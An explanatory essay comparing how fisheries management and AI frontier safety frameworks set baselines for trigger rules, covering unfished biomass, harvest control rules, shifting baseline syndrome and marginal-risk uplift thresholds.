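# Fixed and moving baselines in trigger rules: fisheries reference points and AI uplift thresholds

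## What a trigger compares, and why the choice of baseline matters

A trigger rule requires a set response once a measured quantity crosses a stated line. Fisheries managers use such rules to decide when to cut a catch, and since 2023 AI companies have used them to decide when a new model needs stronger protections. Both groups often define the line relative to another value, called the reference point or baseline. A fishery may have to close when the stock falls below some fraction of its unfished biomass, the estimated size it would have if nobody fished it. An AI company may have to add safeguards when its model helps a would-be weapon maker appreciably more than other tools would. The choice of baseline determines how strict the rule is when it takes effect and how strict it will be ten years later.

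The AI rules are in frontier safety frameworks, documents that state which abilities of a company's models would be dangerous, how the company will test for them and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and in May 2024 sixteen companies promised at a summit in Seoul to write their own. The December 2025 version of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) lists twelve frameworks. California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large developers to publish a framework.

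Most frameworks are built around an if-then commitment. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) gives the general form: if a model has capability X, protections Y must be in place, and the developer delays the model if the protections are not ready. In its worked example, X is the ability to advise a malicious person well enough that they have a substantial chance of making and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. Part of the appeal is political, because people who expect such a model next year and people who never expect one can sign the same commitment. If the condition never comes true, the commitment requires little beyond testing.

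### The parts of a trigger rule

The Carnegie Endowment paper describes an ideal experiment for testing whether a model has capability X. Researchers recruit determined, reasonably talented people with no relevant expertise and tell them to produce and release a particular weapon. One group gets the AI model along with search engines, textbooks and basic equipment. A control group gets everything except the model. Nobody will run this experiment, so companies use approximations, such as laboratory tasks with a harmless pathogen or written questions about biology. But the ideal version clearly shows the parts of a trigger rule.

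The measured quantity is the success rate of the group with the model, and the reference point is the control group's success rate. The margin is how much better the first group must do before the trigger fires. The response is what the company must do then. In the Carnegie example, the company may release the model only where a determined person would reliably fail to get the dangerous advice, and it must guard the model's weights (its numerical parameters) so well that theft is highly unlikely. A company that cannot do both should not deploy the model or even store it.

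Some frameworks also include a safety buffer, which is easy to confuse with the margin. A buffer makes the rule fire early, when tests suggest that a dangerous capability is near, whereas a wide margin makes it fire late.

The ideal experiment tests both whether people with the model succeed reasonably often and whether they beat the control group. Suppose 60 per cent of the control group succeed, compared with 62 per cent of the group with the model. The situation is terrible, but the model has hardly changed it. If the figures are instead 0.1 per cent and 1 per cent, the model has multiplied the success rate by ten, but almost everyone still fails. A rule that uses only one of the tests will miss one of these cases.

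### Four kinds of reference

Suppose a town council wants a street of bars to stay quiet enough for the people who live above them. It measures the sound at a bedroom window at midnight, and if the rule is triggered, the newest bar must turn its music off. One night, with the new bar playing, the meter reads 54 decibels. Whether this triggers the rule depends on what the council compares the reading with.

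The council might write 55 decibels into the rule. This is an absolute threshold, a line stated as a level. The EU's AI Act uses one to class general-purpose models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations as posing systemic risk, and it puts extra duties on their providers. Safety engineering has many more. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) cites the American aviation rule that failures which would prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour.

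The council might instead start from a 2015 measurement of 45 decibels, taken before the first bar opened, and allow 3 decibels more. The limit would then be 48 decibels, and the rule would be triggered. This is a pegged baseline, meaning one that refers to a past state of the world. OpenAI's April 2025 framework uses one for biological and chemical weapons, based on the tools available in 2021.

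But a tram line has come to the street since 2015, and it seems unfair to blame the bars for its noise. An engineer estimates that the street would now measure 47 decibels with every bar shut. With the same margin, the threshold is 50 decibels, which allows the bars slightly more noise, though the rule still fires. The engineer's figure is a counterfactual baseline, an estimate of what would exist today without the regulated activity. Nobody can measure it directly while the bars are open. Google DeepMind's framework of September 2025 refers to a "baseline without generative AI", and unfished biomass is also a counterfactual baseline.

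Finally, the council might compare the new bar with the street as it is tonight, when the other bars are busy. Without the new bar the meter reads 52, so the threshold is 55 and the rule is not triggered. A moving baseline like this one covers whatever is available now, including the products of the regulated activity. Microsoft's framework of February 2025 measures a model against current tools, including open-weight models, which cannot be recalled because anyone can download their parameters.

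### How dangerous in total, and how much more

The resident whose bedroom window faces the street wants to know how loud it is, while the owner of the new bar would rather talk about how much louder one more bar makes the street.

In AI, the resident's question is about the total risk from all sources, which Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) call absolute risk in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*. The owner's question is about marginal risk, the risk that a model adds over a chosen baseline. Koessler and colleagues think it is usually better to limit marginal risk than absolute risk where AI worsens an existing danger such as cyberattacks. Where AI would create a new danger, such as a system that escapes human control, there is no earlier level to subtract. Koessler and colleagues also warn against stating added risk as a percentage of the earlier level. A 5 per cent rise in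 deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5 per cent rise in deaths from shark attacks, so an assessor should state the extra deaths or extra probability instead.

The two answers can differ greatly. *Marginal Risk is BS*, a post on the forum LessWrong, attacks the concept of marginal risk as an excuse to keep building dangerous systems because other people are building them too. A commenter on the post imagines three developers, each independently 80 per cent likely to cause a catastrophe. With all three, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.2³, or 99.2 per cent. Without the third, it is 1 − 0.2², or 96 per cent. The third developer therefore adds 3.2 percentage points, a small fraction of the total risk. This is a good argument against treating a small marginal risk as proof of safety, but a weaker one against measuring marginal risk at all, since the 3.2 points are the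 part that the third developer's decision changes.

### Why developers compare at all

Regulators of aircraft and reactors limit total risk directly. In Britain, a nuclear plant is unacceptable if it exposes a member of the public to a risk of death above one in 10,000 a year, and broadly acceptable if the risk is below one in a million. Why not limit the total risk from AI in the same way?

The main reason not to base a trigger directly on risk is that nobody can yet estimate the risk with any confidence. Koessler and colleagues point out that there are few past incidents to learn from, that rare and very severe events are hard to estimate in any field, and that no single party has all the relevant facts, since companies know what their models can do and governments hold the intelligence on who might misuse them. A company whose release depends on a low estimate also has a reason to produce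 one. The paper recommends letting risk estimates inform decisions and help set capability thresholds, but not letting them decide anything alone.

A comparison avoids much of this trouble, because one can test whether a model helps people do better without knowing how likely an attack is in a given year. *MARIA* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) similarly proposes that an organisation which cannot tell how often a new AI system is right should compare it with the process it replaces. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) makes this kind of comparison for the evaluation of tenders. Across 200 synthetic cases, a human working with an AI system gave inconsistent decisions slightly less often than two humans did (the difference was 0.2 per cent), and the paper concludes that the new arrangement is no worse than the old. That may well be so, but the figure doesn't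 show whether two humans choose good tenders in the first place, and anyone relying on such a comparison has to assume that the existing process is safe.

For dangerous capabilities, the measurable difference is uplift, which is how much a model improves what a person can do compared with the baseline tools. A trial can measure uplift, but estimating marginal risk also requires knowing how many people want to do harm, whether they can get the model, and how well society would defend itself.

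*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) is the usual reference for marginal risk in AI. Kapoor and colleagues wrote it during a dispute over whether companies should release model weights to the public, and thought the two sides were talking past each other. One researcher would show that an open model gives accurate information about pandemic pathogens and conclude that it was dangerous, while another would find the same information on the internet and conclude that it was not. They proposed asking what risk open models add compared with closed models, older technologies such as web search, or another relevant reference point.

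Kapoor and colleagues turned this into a six-step procedure. The analyst first names the threat and the people who might carry it out, then establishes how much of that risk exists without open models, and then what defences exist. The fourth step is to present evidence that the models add to the risk. The last two examine how easily new defences could absorb the added risk and what assumptions the analysis rests on. Kapoor and colleagues found six of seven earlier studies of misuse incomplete by this standard. They said that these six could not, on their own, show an increase in risk, but that this did not make them wrong.

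The procedure does not always favour release. They judged the marginal risk of open models low for the automated discovery of software vulnerabilities, because attackers had long had automated tools and defenders could use the new models too. This judgement was about the models of early 2024, and it assumed that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. They judged the marginal risk considerable for sexual images of real people made without their consent. Photoshop had existed for years, but an open image model could learn a particular person's likeness, needed no special skill to use once somebody had adapted it, and often ran on a phone.

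The case for comparing is strong, but it does not require a particular baseline. Kapoor and colleagues explicitly allow several, including hypothetical ones. That freedom does little harm in a single policy study, because readers can see which comparison the analyst has made. The choice of baseline matters more once a company writes the comparison into a rule and applies that rule to successive models.

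### Who can move the baseline

A relative limit can be as safe as a fixed number. For the bars, "no more than 3 decibels above 2015" means roughly "no more than twice the sound energy of 2015", and that ratio is exactly as firm as a limit of 48 decibels. Fisheries rules that refer to unfished biomass, the stock that would exist without fishing, are also ratios, and a fleet cannot enlarge that stock by fishing harder.

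The choice between a fixed and a moving baseline matters when the regulated activity can shift the moving one. On the night of the measurement, the absolute rule and the moving rule both set the limit at 55 decibels. Once the new bar has its licence, its music counts as part of the street's background noise. The background is now 54 decibels, so the moving rule gives the next applicant a limit of 57, even though the council never voted to allow more noise.

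The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), a report from an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, presents developers with a choice between a static standard from some past year and an assessment of what a model adds to everything already possible. One of its objections to static standards is that threats also change for reasons unrelated to AI. That objection is fair, but there is a third option. A counterfactual baseline includes the unrelated changes and excludes those caused by AI, although someone has to estimate it and others can dispute the estimate.

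Developers have often left unclear which baseline they mean. In 2024, Koessler and colleagues asked whether the baseline for an AI risk should include current AI systems and, if so, whether a company's own systems count or only those of its competitors. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* reviews the companies' policies and finds them inconsistent on this point. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns that with shifting baselines, absolute risk across the industry may rise undetected. Such a rise would be permissive drift, in which the total risk that a rule allows increases gradually without the trigger ever firing. Do relative thresholds drift in this way, and if so, under what conditions?

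## How fisheries tie their triggers to an unfished stock

Fisheries managers have used relative triggers since at least the early 1990s, so their rules are a good place to look for drift. Many of those rules compare a stock with its unfished biomass (B<sub>0</sub>). Biomass here usually means spawning biomass, the total weight of mature fish or of mature females only.

Managers divide the current biomass, B, by B<sub>0</sub> and check whether the result is above or below a threshold. This comparison is easy, and most of the work is in estimating the two numbers, because nobody can directly measure the biomass in the sea, let alone the biomass that would be there without fishing.

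### From catch records to B and B<sub>0</sub>

The Australian Fisheries Management Authority's *Harvest Strategy Framework for the Southern and Eastern Scalefish and Shark Fishery* (2009), last amended in 2024, lists the data that go into such an estimate. Skippers log what they catch and what they throw back. Observers on the boats and in port measure samples of the catch, and a contractor works out the ages of sampled fish from their ear bones. Research trawls and acoustic surveys show whether a species has become more or less common.

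None of this gives the stock's weight in tonnes. A survey that nets half as many flathead as the last one suggests only that there are half as many flathead. Scientists can estimate the weight by comparing the survey index with the catch record. Suppose boats take 2,000 tonnes in a year when young fish exactly replace those that die naturally, and the index falls by a tenth. Then 2,000 tonnes was about a tenth of the stock, so the stock weighed about 20,000 tonnes before the catch. The method depends on the stock having visibly responded to fishing. Methot, Karp and colleagues (2025) warn in *Technical Guidance for Estimating Reference Points Used for Stock Status Determination* that the simplest models give very uncertain answers unless the record includes heavy catches followed by declines and light catches followed by recoveries.

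A full assessment applies the same logic to every age group at once. Scientists build a simulated population whose fish grow, spawn and die, some of natural causes and some in nets. They adjust its parameters until it roughly reproduces the catches, ages and survey trends on record, and then read the current biomass off the simulation. For B<sub>0</sub> they calculate what the same population would weigh without the nets:

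B<sub>0</sub> = R<sub>0</sub> × SPR<sub>0</sub>

R<sub>0</sub> is the number of young fish, called recruits, that would join an unfished stock in an average year. SPR<sub>0</sub> is the spawning biomass that each recruit would contribute, on average, if only natural causes killed it. B<sub>0</sub> is the product of the two, so 10 million recruits a year and 2 kilograms per recruit give a B<sub>0</sub> of 20,000 tonnes.

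Growth, maturity and natural death rates determine SPR<sub>0</sub>. R<sub>0</sub> is harder to pin down, because the scientists also need to know how far the supply of young fish drops when there are fewer parents. Most assessments that model this use a curve named after the biologists Beverton and Holt:

R = 4hR<sub>0</sub>B / [B<sub>0</sub>(1 − h) + B(5h − 1)]

R is the number of recruits that a spawning biomass of B produces. The parameter h, called steepness, is the fraction of unfished recruitment that remains when spawning biomass falls to 20 per cent of B<sub>0</sub>. Substituting B = 0.2B<sub>0</sub> into the formula gives R = hR<sub>0</sub>. A stock at that level still produces 75 per cent of its unfished recruitment if steepness is 0.75, but only 40 per cent if steepness is 0.40, in which case it will recover far more slowly.

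Steepness is hard to estimate because recruitment varies from year to year with the weather and currents, and because fishing had shrunk many stocks long before anyone began to record ages. Assessors therefore often borrow a value from similar species or fix one. Methot and colleagues counted 35 American stocks with a fixed steepness in early 2024 and 14 with an estimated one. They caution that fixing steepness largely determines the reference points in advance, regardless of the stock's own data.

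### From the ratio to a catch

Managers usually choose two kinds of reference point. A target is the stock size they want, and a limit is the size below which they consider the risk to the stock unacceptable. Australia's *Commonwealth Fisheries Harvest Strategy Policy* (Department of Agriculture and Water Resources, 2018) sets the target at the stock size that yields the largest profit. This is larger than the size that yields the largest sustainable catch, since plentiful fish are cheaper to catch. Where nobody has estimated the most profitable size, the default is 48 per cent of B<sub>0</sub>, which is 1.2 times the 40 per cent assumed to give the largest sustainable catch. The limit may never be lower than 20 per cent of B<sub>0</sub>. Managers must keep stocks above the limit at least 90 per cent of the time, and targeted fishing must stop if a stock falls below it.

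A harvest control rule turns the ratio B/B<sub>0</sub> into a permitted rate of fishing. For its best-assessed stocks, the Australian Fisheries Management Authority uses this one:

- F = F<sub>48</sub> when B/B<sub>0</sub> is above 0.35
- F = F<sub>48</sub> × (B/B<sub>0</sub> − 0.20) / (0.35 − 0.20) when B/B<sub>0</sub> is between 0.20 and 0.35
- F = 0 when B/B<sub>0</sub> is below 0.20

F is the fishing mortality rate, roughly the share of the stock that boats remove in a year. F<sub>48</sub> is the rate that would hold the stock at 48 per cent of B<sub>0</sub> in the long run. For example, an invented stock might have a B<sub>0</sub> of 20,000 tonnes and an F<sub>48</sub> that removes 10 per cent of the fish each year.

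| Stock as a share of B<sub>0</sub> | Current biomass | Permitted rate | Catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10,000 tonnes | 10% | 1,000 tonnes |
| 35% | 7,000 tonnes | 10% | 700 tonnes |
| 27.5% | 5,500 tonnes | 5% | 275 tonnes |
| 18% | 3,600 tonnes | 0% | none |

As the stock falls from 35 to 27.5 per cent of its unfished level, it shrinks by about a fifth, but the catch shrinks by three-fifths because the boats also take a smaller share of the stock. The rule therefore reduces the catch substantially well before the stock reaches the limit.

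The full rate still applies at 35 per cent, well below the target of 48 per cent, to allow for natural fluctuations in the stock and errors in the assessment. Even with perfect assessments, a stock would often fall below 48 per cent naturally, and a rule that cut fishing every time would make the catch vary for no good reason. The figure of 35 comes from an older rule, in which the rate began to fall at 40 per cent. The authority kept the sloping part of the old rule but capped the rate at the lower F<sub>48</sub>, and the slope meets the cap at 35 per cent.

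To set a quota, managers start with the formula's recommended catch and subtract the fish they expect boats to discard and the fish they expect state-managed boats to catch. They normally limit the change in quota from one season to the next to 50 per cent, unless that limit would put the stock at significant risk. Even when the recommended catch is zero, they may set a small quota for accidental catches, since nets set for one species also catch others.

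### The same baseline with different lines

The New Zealand Ministry of Fisheries' *Harvest Strategy Standard for New Zealand Fisheries* (2008) sets two limits. A stock that falls below the soft limit needs a formal rebuilding plan with a deadline, and if it falls below the hard limit, the ministry considers closing the fishery. The default soft limit is 20 per cent of B<sub>0</sub> or half of B<sub>MSY</sub>, whichever is higher. B<sub>MSY</sub> is the average size of a stock under the fishing rate that gives the largest sustainable catch. The default hard limit is 10 per cent of B<sub>0</sub> or a quarter of B<sub>MSY</sub>, whichever is higher. A stock breaches either limit when the probability that it is below that limit exceeds 50 per cent, but a closed fishery cannot reopen until there is a 70 per cent probability that the stock is back above the soft limit.

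These percentages were contentious. The New Zealand Ministry of Fisheries' *Harvest Strategy Standard*, a paper on the consultation, records submissions that a hard limit of 10 per cent ran a very high risk of complete collapse. On the other side, the seafood industry's council objected that the proposed percentages were arbitrary and that B<sub>MSY</sub> averages only 25 to 30 per cent of B<sub>0</sub>. If the council was right, half of B<sub>MSY</sub> would be 12.5 to 15 per cent of B<sub>0</sub>, so the 20 per cent limit would usually apply. Both sides accepted that there should be limits but disagreed about how low to set them.

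In the United States, regional councils choose their own methods. Methot and colleagues report that only the Pacific and Mid-Atlantic councils estimate B<sub>MSY</sub> as a percentage of B<sub>0</sub>. The approach suits the west coast and Alaska better than New England, where people have fished for so long that the data contain little information about an unfished stock. The default for Pacific groundfish is 40 per cent of B<sub>0</sub>, or 25 per cent for flatfish. Under the Pacific council's "40:10" rule, as described in the New Zealand standard, the fishing rate is constant above 40 per cent of B<sub>0</sub> and falls in a straight line to zero at 10 per cent.

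Managers of Antarctic krill instead choose a constant harvest rate in advance. The international commission responsible, CCAMLR (2025), simulates the stock for 20 years, drawing its starting size and yearly recruitment at random from plausible ranges. It finds the harvest rate that gives a 10 per cent probability of the spawning stock falling below 20 per cent of its median level before exploitation. It then finds the rate that leaves the median stock after 20 years at 75 per cent of that pre-exploitation median, and adopts the lower of the two rates (CCAMLR, 2023). The 75 per cent target is high because whales, seals and penguins also eat krill.

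| Fishery | Target or equivalent, as a share of B<sub>0</sub> | Lower lines |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | 48% | Fishing rate falls below 35%; targeted fishing stops below 20% |
| New Zealand | No fixed percentage; the limits imply about 40% | Rebuilding plan below 20%; closure considered below 10% |
| US Pacific groundfish (except flatfish) | 40% | Fishing rate falls below 40% and reaches zero at 10% |
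| Antarctic krill | 75% after 20 years | 10% probability of falling below 20% within 20 years |

These rules share a baseline but differ in strictness. When a stock is at 18 per cent of B<sub>0</sub>, Australia ends targeted fishing, while New Zealand requires a rebuilding plan but can leave the fishery open. The 40:10 formula on its own allows (18 − 10) / (40 − 10), or 27 per cent, of the full rate, although an American stock that low would normally need a rebuilding plan as well.

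Even a cautious harvest rate doesn't guarantee a well-founded catch limit, because managers have to multiply it by a biomass estimate, which may be out of date. The campaign group Blue Marine Foundation complains in its *Open Letter Regarding the Modern Reality of Antarctic Krill Fishing* (2026) that managers still base the krill limit for the southwest Atlantic on a survey from 2000 instead of a newer one from 2019.

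The *technical review of the harvest strategy policy* by Australia's Department of Agriculture, Fisheries and Forestry raised the option of a more stable default target of around 50 per cent, which would depend less on commercial operators' profits. The department's *Commonwealth fisheries policies review* (2026) found the existing approach consistent with the law.

### Overfished and overfishing

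American rules set separate limits for the size of a stock and the rate at which it is fished. A stock is overfished when its spawning biomass drops below a minimum, which each council should set between half of B<sub>MSY</sub> and B<sub>MSY</sub> itself. For some Pacific groundfish, the minimum is 25 per cent of B<sub>0</sub>. Overfishing occurs when the fishing rate in a given year exceeds a maximum, usually the rate that would produce the largest sustainable catch.

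A stock can fail one test and pass the other. Suppose a fleet fishes a healthy stock, at 60 per cent of B<sub>0</sub>, at twice the maximum rate. Overfishing is occurring, but the stock is not yet overfished, and managers still have time to act. Now suppose the stock has fallen to 15 per cent of B<sub>0</sub> and all fishing has stopped. Overfishing is no longer occurring, but the stock is overfished and may remain so for many years while it grows back. With only the stock test, managers would get no warning in the first case, and with only the rate test, they would have no reason to keep rebuilding the stock in the second.

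The government must also report a stock as approaching an overfished condition if it has more than a 50 per cent chance of dropping below the minimum within two years.

Managers can test for overfishing by comparing the estimated fishing rate with the maximum rate, or by converting the maximum into tonnes and comparing it with the catch. The catch test is quicker, because landings are known within months and a new assessment may take years. But Methot and colleagues point out the two tests can disagree. Suppose the maximum rate is 15 per cent and scientists project a stock of 10,000 tonnes, so the limit is 1,500 tonnes. The fleet lands 1,400 tonnes and passes the catch test. A later assessment puts that year's stock at only 8,000 tonnes, so the fleet took 17.5 per cent of it and overfishing had occurred.

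### When the estimate changes and the fish do not

An error in B<sub>0</sub> can change a stock's status just as easily. If the invented Australian stock, with a B<sub>0</sub> of 20,000 tonnes and a full fishing rate of 10 per cent, now weighs 4,800 tonnes, it is at 24 per cent of B<sub>0</sub>. That is above the limit, and the control rule permits a catch of 128 tonnes.

Then somebody finds old landing records in a harbour office showing that boats took far more fish in the early decades than anyone had assumed. The scientists raise B<sub>0</sub> to 25,000 tonnes, but their estimate of the current stock stays at 4,800. The ratio is now 19.2 per cent, so the stock is below the limit and targeted fishing must stop. If the new evidence had instead lowered B<sub>0</sub> to 16,000 tonnes, the same current stock would have given a ratio of 30 per cent and a permitted catch of 320 tonnes.

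The example is a little unfair because it holds B fixed while B<sub>0</sub> changes. The same model estimates both, and new data will often shift them together. If an assessment overstates both by a quarter, their ratio is correct. This is an advantage of a relative threshold, although the catch would still be a quarter too large, since managers apply the permitted rate to B. The ratio does not protect against errors that affect only the past, such as missing early catches, or against a wrong steepness. A less productive stock must have been larger to supply the same catches, so a lower steepness tends to mean a higher B<sub>0</sub>.

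### Why fishing harder does not lower B<sub>0</sub>

Despite this uncertainty, the fleet cannot make the rule more lenient by catching more fish, because scientists calculate both R<sub>0</sub> and SPR<sub>0</sub> with fishing set to zero. A bigger catch this year lowers B, the numerator of B/B<sub>0</sub>, but doesn't change B<sub>0</sub>. If anything, large recorded catches raise the estimate of B<sub>0</sub>, since the stock must once have been big enough to supply them.

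A rule without such an anchor can miss a steady decline. For example, managers might compare each year's stock with the average of the previous five years and act only if it is below 80 per cent of that average. A fleet that shrinks the stock by 5 per cent a year would never trigger this rule, because each year's stock would be about 86 per cent of the average. After 32 years, less than a fifth of the original stock would be left. Under the Australian rule, with the original stock as B<sub>0</sub>, the permitted rate would have started to fall in the 21st year, and targeted fishing would have had to stop by the 32nd.

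B<sub>0</sub> is meant to exclude the effects of fishing, but some can enter the calculation through biological measurements. Assessors often use recent data on growth and maturity, and Methot and colleagues note that fishing may be partly responsible for changes in these traits, because fish in a thinned-out stock can develop differently. B<sub>0</sub> can also be wrong because the sea has changed. Australia's current targets and limits assume an equilibrium or average B<sub>0</sub>, according to its fisheries research corporation (FRDC), whereas some fisheries elsewhere use reference points that change with the environment.

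Some stocks have no reliable biomass estimate, and so no usable estimate of B<sub>0</sub>. For these, the Australian Fisheries Management Authority relies on catch rates, meaning how many fish a boat lands for a given amount of effort. Few of these records go back to the start of fishing, so the authority picks a period when catches and catch rates were fairly stable, by default 1986 to 1995, and assumes that the stock was then at its target of 48 per cent of B<sub>0</sub>. It normally takes 15 per cent off the recommended catch to allow for the extra uncertainty.

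Fishing after 1995 cannot lower that baseline, but fishing before 1986 may have lowered it. If a stock was really at 30 per cent of B<sub>0</sub> in the reference period, managers who think they are aiming for 48 per cent are actually aiming for 30 per cent, and the level they call 20 per cent is actually 12.5 per cent.

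## Shifting baselines, and when fisheries move the reference point

A reference period that starts after decades of fishing, as Australia's may, is one case of a wider problem that the fisheries biologist Daniel Pauly described in his 1995 essay *Anecdotes and the Shifting Baseline Syndrome of Fisheries*. He argued that each generation of fisheries scientists treats the stocks at the start of its career as normal and measures later losses from there. The stocks have shrunk further by the time the next generation starts work, and that generation takes the smaller stocks as its baseline. The baseline falls without anyone deciding to lower it, and after a few generations scientists may be trying to restore a stock to a size that their predecessors would have called a collapse.

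Pauly thought old anecdotes could help. A colleague's grandfather, who fished for mackerel between Denmark and Sweden in the 1920s, used to complain that bluefin tuna, which nobody would buy, got tangled in his nets. A scientist who started work there decades later, with only recent surveys, would have had little reason to think tuna were missing.

Shifting baseline syndrome is most harmful when people must choose a reference point from memory or a short record. A model that calculates B<sub>0</sub> from a century of catches is less vulnerable, but many records are shorter. The Australian assessment of eastern jackass morwong, a bottom-dwelling fish, starts in 1915, but the one for redfish starts in 1975.

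### Do people's baselines really shift?

Sáenz-Arroyo, Roberts and colleagues interviewed 108 Mexican fishers from three generations for the best-known test of shifting baselines, *Rapidly shifting environmental baselines among fishers of the Gulf of California* (2005). Fish populations there had fallen steeply over 60 years. Old fishers named five times as many depleted species as young fishers did, and four times as many once-productive fishing sites. Old fishers' best daily catches of Gulf grouper were up to 25 times as large as those of young fishers. Few young fishers realised that large species had ever been common or that sites near the shore had been productive.

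Some of these differences would appear even if nobody's idea of normal had shifted. Someone who has fished for 40 years has had more chances at a record day, and more time to watch a species disappear, than someone who has fished for five. Old fishers may also exaggerate. The last finding is closest to Pauly's argument because it concerns what young fishers believe about a time before their own.

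Other interviews show a similar pattern. In *Fishers’ knowledge detects ecological decay in the Mediterranean Sea*, novices named 2.5 depleted species on average, experienced fishers 3.7 and veterans 5.4, although experience explained only about 17 per cent of the variation between individuals. *An interdisciplinary approach* covers large fish in a lagoon system in northwestern Mexico. Catches there had risen by 225 per cent in 13 years, but fishers' accounts implied that the weight of the heaviest fish had fallen by 57 per cent over four decades. Only fishers over 55 thought the population had fallen drastically.

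Photographs avoid the problem of faulty memory. In *Documenting Loss of Large Trophy Fish from the Florida Keys*, McClenachan (2009) used pictures from Key West, where the crews of recreational fishing boats hang the biggest fish from each day trip on a display board. The boards had stayed the same size, so she could measure each fish against them and estimate its weight from its length. She measured 865 fish in photographs taken between 1956 and 1985, and 410 in pictures she took in 2007. The average trophy fish weighed 19.9 kilograms in the late 1950s and 2.3 kilograms in 2007.

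Most of the decline came from a change in species. Large groupers made up two-thirds of the displayed weight in the late 1950s, while small snappers made up 72 per cent of the displayed fish in 2007. Within most groups, the fish had not become significantly smaller. Part of the decline was due to regulation, because crews may no longer land goliath or Nassau grouper. But it remained significant when McClenachan left out all protected species.

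The photographs show that the fish changed, but not what anyone thought was normal. McClenachan had only indirect evidence of that. The inflation-adjusted price of a trip stayed between $40 and $48 a day for half a century, and the number of passengers per trip did not fall between 1982 and 2006. She reads this as a shifted baseline among anglers, who kept paying the same for much smaller fish. She may be right, but tourists might also have been paying mainly for a day on a boat.

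Even the 1950s photographs show a depleted reef, because commercial boats had been catching large groupers there since at least the 1880s and had reduced the number of sharks in the 1930s and 1940s. Aguilera (2009) quotes the oceanographer Jeremy Jackson, McClenachan's adviser, as saying that managers in the Florida Keys mistook the reefs of the 1980s for pristine ones. This is exactly Pauly's complaint, but it is an expert's opinion of his colleagues rather than the result of a test.

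The evidence for shifting baseline syndrome is weaker among people who set targets. *Investigating the implications of shifting baseline syndrome on conservation* found signs of the syndrome when it asked the British public about ten bird species. But *Is there evidence of shifting baseline syndrome* (2021) interviewed 44 professionals and volunteers who monitor birds in England or set targets for them, and their experience had no significant effect on how many birds they thought there were, had been or should be. The sample is small, but the study calculated that any effect a larger one might detect would be too small to matter much in practice. Perhaps people who work with population records rely less on memory. If so, the syndrome is still a good reason to write baselines down and keep old data, but it doesn't justify assuming that every manager's baseline has shifted.

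### When the old B<sub>0</sub> is out of reach

Looking further back helps only if the old conditions could return. In *Implementation of dynamic reference points and harvest strategies*, a report for Australia's fisheries research corporation, Penney, Bessell-Browne and colleagues (2024) describe several southeastern Australian stocks that did not recover to their targets even after managers cut catches substantially. One explanation is that the sea now supports fewer of these fish. If so, the usual B<sub>0</sub>, which is calculated on the assumption that productivity varies around a constant average, overestimates how large the stock would be today if it had never been fished.

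Managers can respond by rebasing, which means deliberately replacing one baseline with another. There are three main ways to do it.

**Dynamic B<sub>0</sub>** is an estimate of how large the stock would be this year if nobody had ever fished it, given the conditions that young fish actually faced. Scientists first run the ordinary assessment to estimate how many recruits joined the stock each year. They divide each estimate by the number that the recruitment curve predicts for that year's spawning biomass. If the curve predicts 8 million recruits and the assessment estimates 4 million, the ratio is 0.5. Then they rerun the simulated population from the beginning with no catches. An unfished stock has more parents, so the curve predicts more recruits, but the scientists multiply each year's prediction by that year's ratio so that the rerun still reflects good and bad years for young fish.

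Adding up the surviving fish gives the baseline for year y. In simplified form:

B<sub>0,y</sub> = Σ<sub>a</sub> R<sub>y−a</sub> × S<sub>a</sub> × W<sub>a</sub>

R<sub>y−a</sub> is the number of recruits a years earlier in the rerun, S<sub>a</sub> is the share of them that would survive natural mortality to age a, and W<sub>a</sub> is the average spawning biomass of a fish of that age. The sum runs over all ages. If recruitment stays poor, the big year-classes gradually die off and the baseline falls. The Western and Central Pacific Fisheries Commission, which manages tuna, has used baselines of this kind for about a decade.

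To use a **regime-specific average**, scientists assume that productivity changed at a particular date and then settled at a new level. They recalculate R<sub>0</sub>, and with it B<sub>0</sub>, using only the years after the change. They can find the date by testing, year by year, whether new recruitment values differ significantly from the current regime's average. Australian scientists also score the wider case for a change, including data quality, the model's assumptions and whether anyone has a plausible explanation.

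A moving window sets the baseline at average recruitment over a recent period, such as the last ten years, and drops the oldest year whenever it adds a new one. Nobody has to identify a turning point, but the window discards most of the record, so a few unusual years can shift the baseline a lot.

A more serious flaw of a simple window is that fishing can lower the baseline, which cannot happen with the usual B<sub>0</sub>. In the earlier invented example, a B<sub>0</sub> of 20,000 tonnes came from 10 million recruits a year at 2 kilograms each. If boats hold that stock at 20 per cent of B<sub>0</sub> and steepness is 0.75, it produces only 7.5 million recruits a year, even in a stable environment. After ten years of this, the window gives a B<sub>0</sub> of 15,000 tonnes. A regime-specific average can go wrong in the same way if the stock was heavily fished throughout the new regime. Dynamic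 B<sub>0</sub> is meant to avoid this, because the stock-recruitment curve already allows for the shortage of parents and only the remaining shortfall in recruits counts as environmental.

### One stock with two classifications

Suppose the invented stock now weighs 3,600 tonnes, and for many years recruitment has been half of what the curve predicts. Scientists who attribute this to the environment rerun the model without fishing and find that the stock would settle at about 9,100 tonnes. This is less than half of 20,000 tonnes because fewer young fish eventually means fewer parents. Under the Australian control rule, with a full fishing rate of 10 per cent, the two baselines lead to very different decisions.

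| | Static B<sub>0</sub> | Dynamic B<sub>0</sub> |
|---|---|---|
| Unfished biomass | 20,000 tonnes | 9,100 tonnes |
| Current biomass | 3,600 tonnes | 3,600 tonnes |
| Current as a share of unfished | 18% | 40% |
| Limit, at 20% of unfished | 4,000 tonnes | 1,820 tonnes |
| Permitted targeted catch | none | 360 tonnes |

If the environment really has halved recruitment, dynamic B<sub>0</sub> is a better counterfactual baseline than static B<sub>0</sub> for measuring the effect of fishing. Fishing has reduced the stock to 40 per cent of what it would otherwise be today, and most of the remaining loss has another cause.

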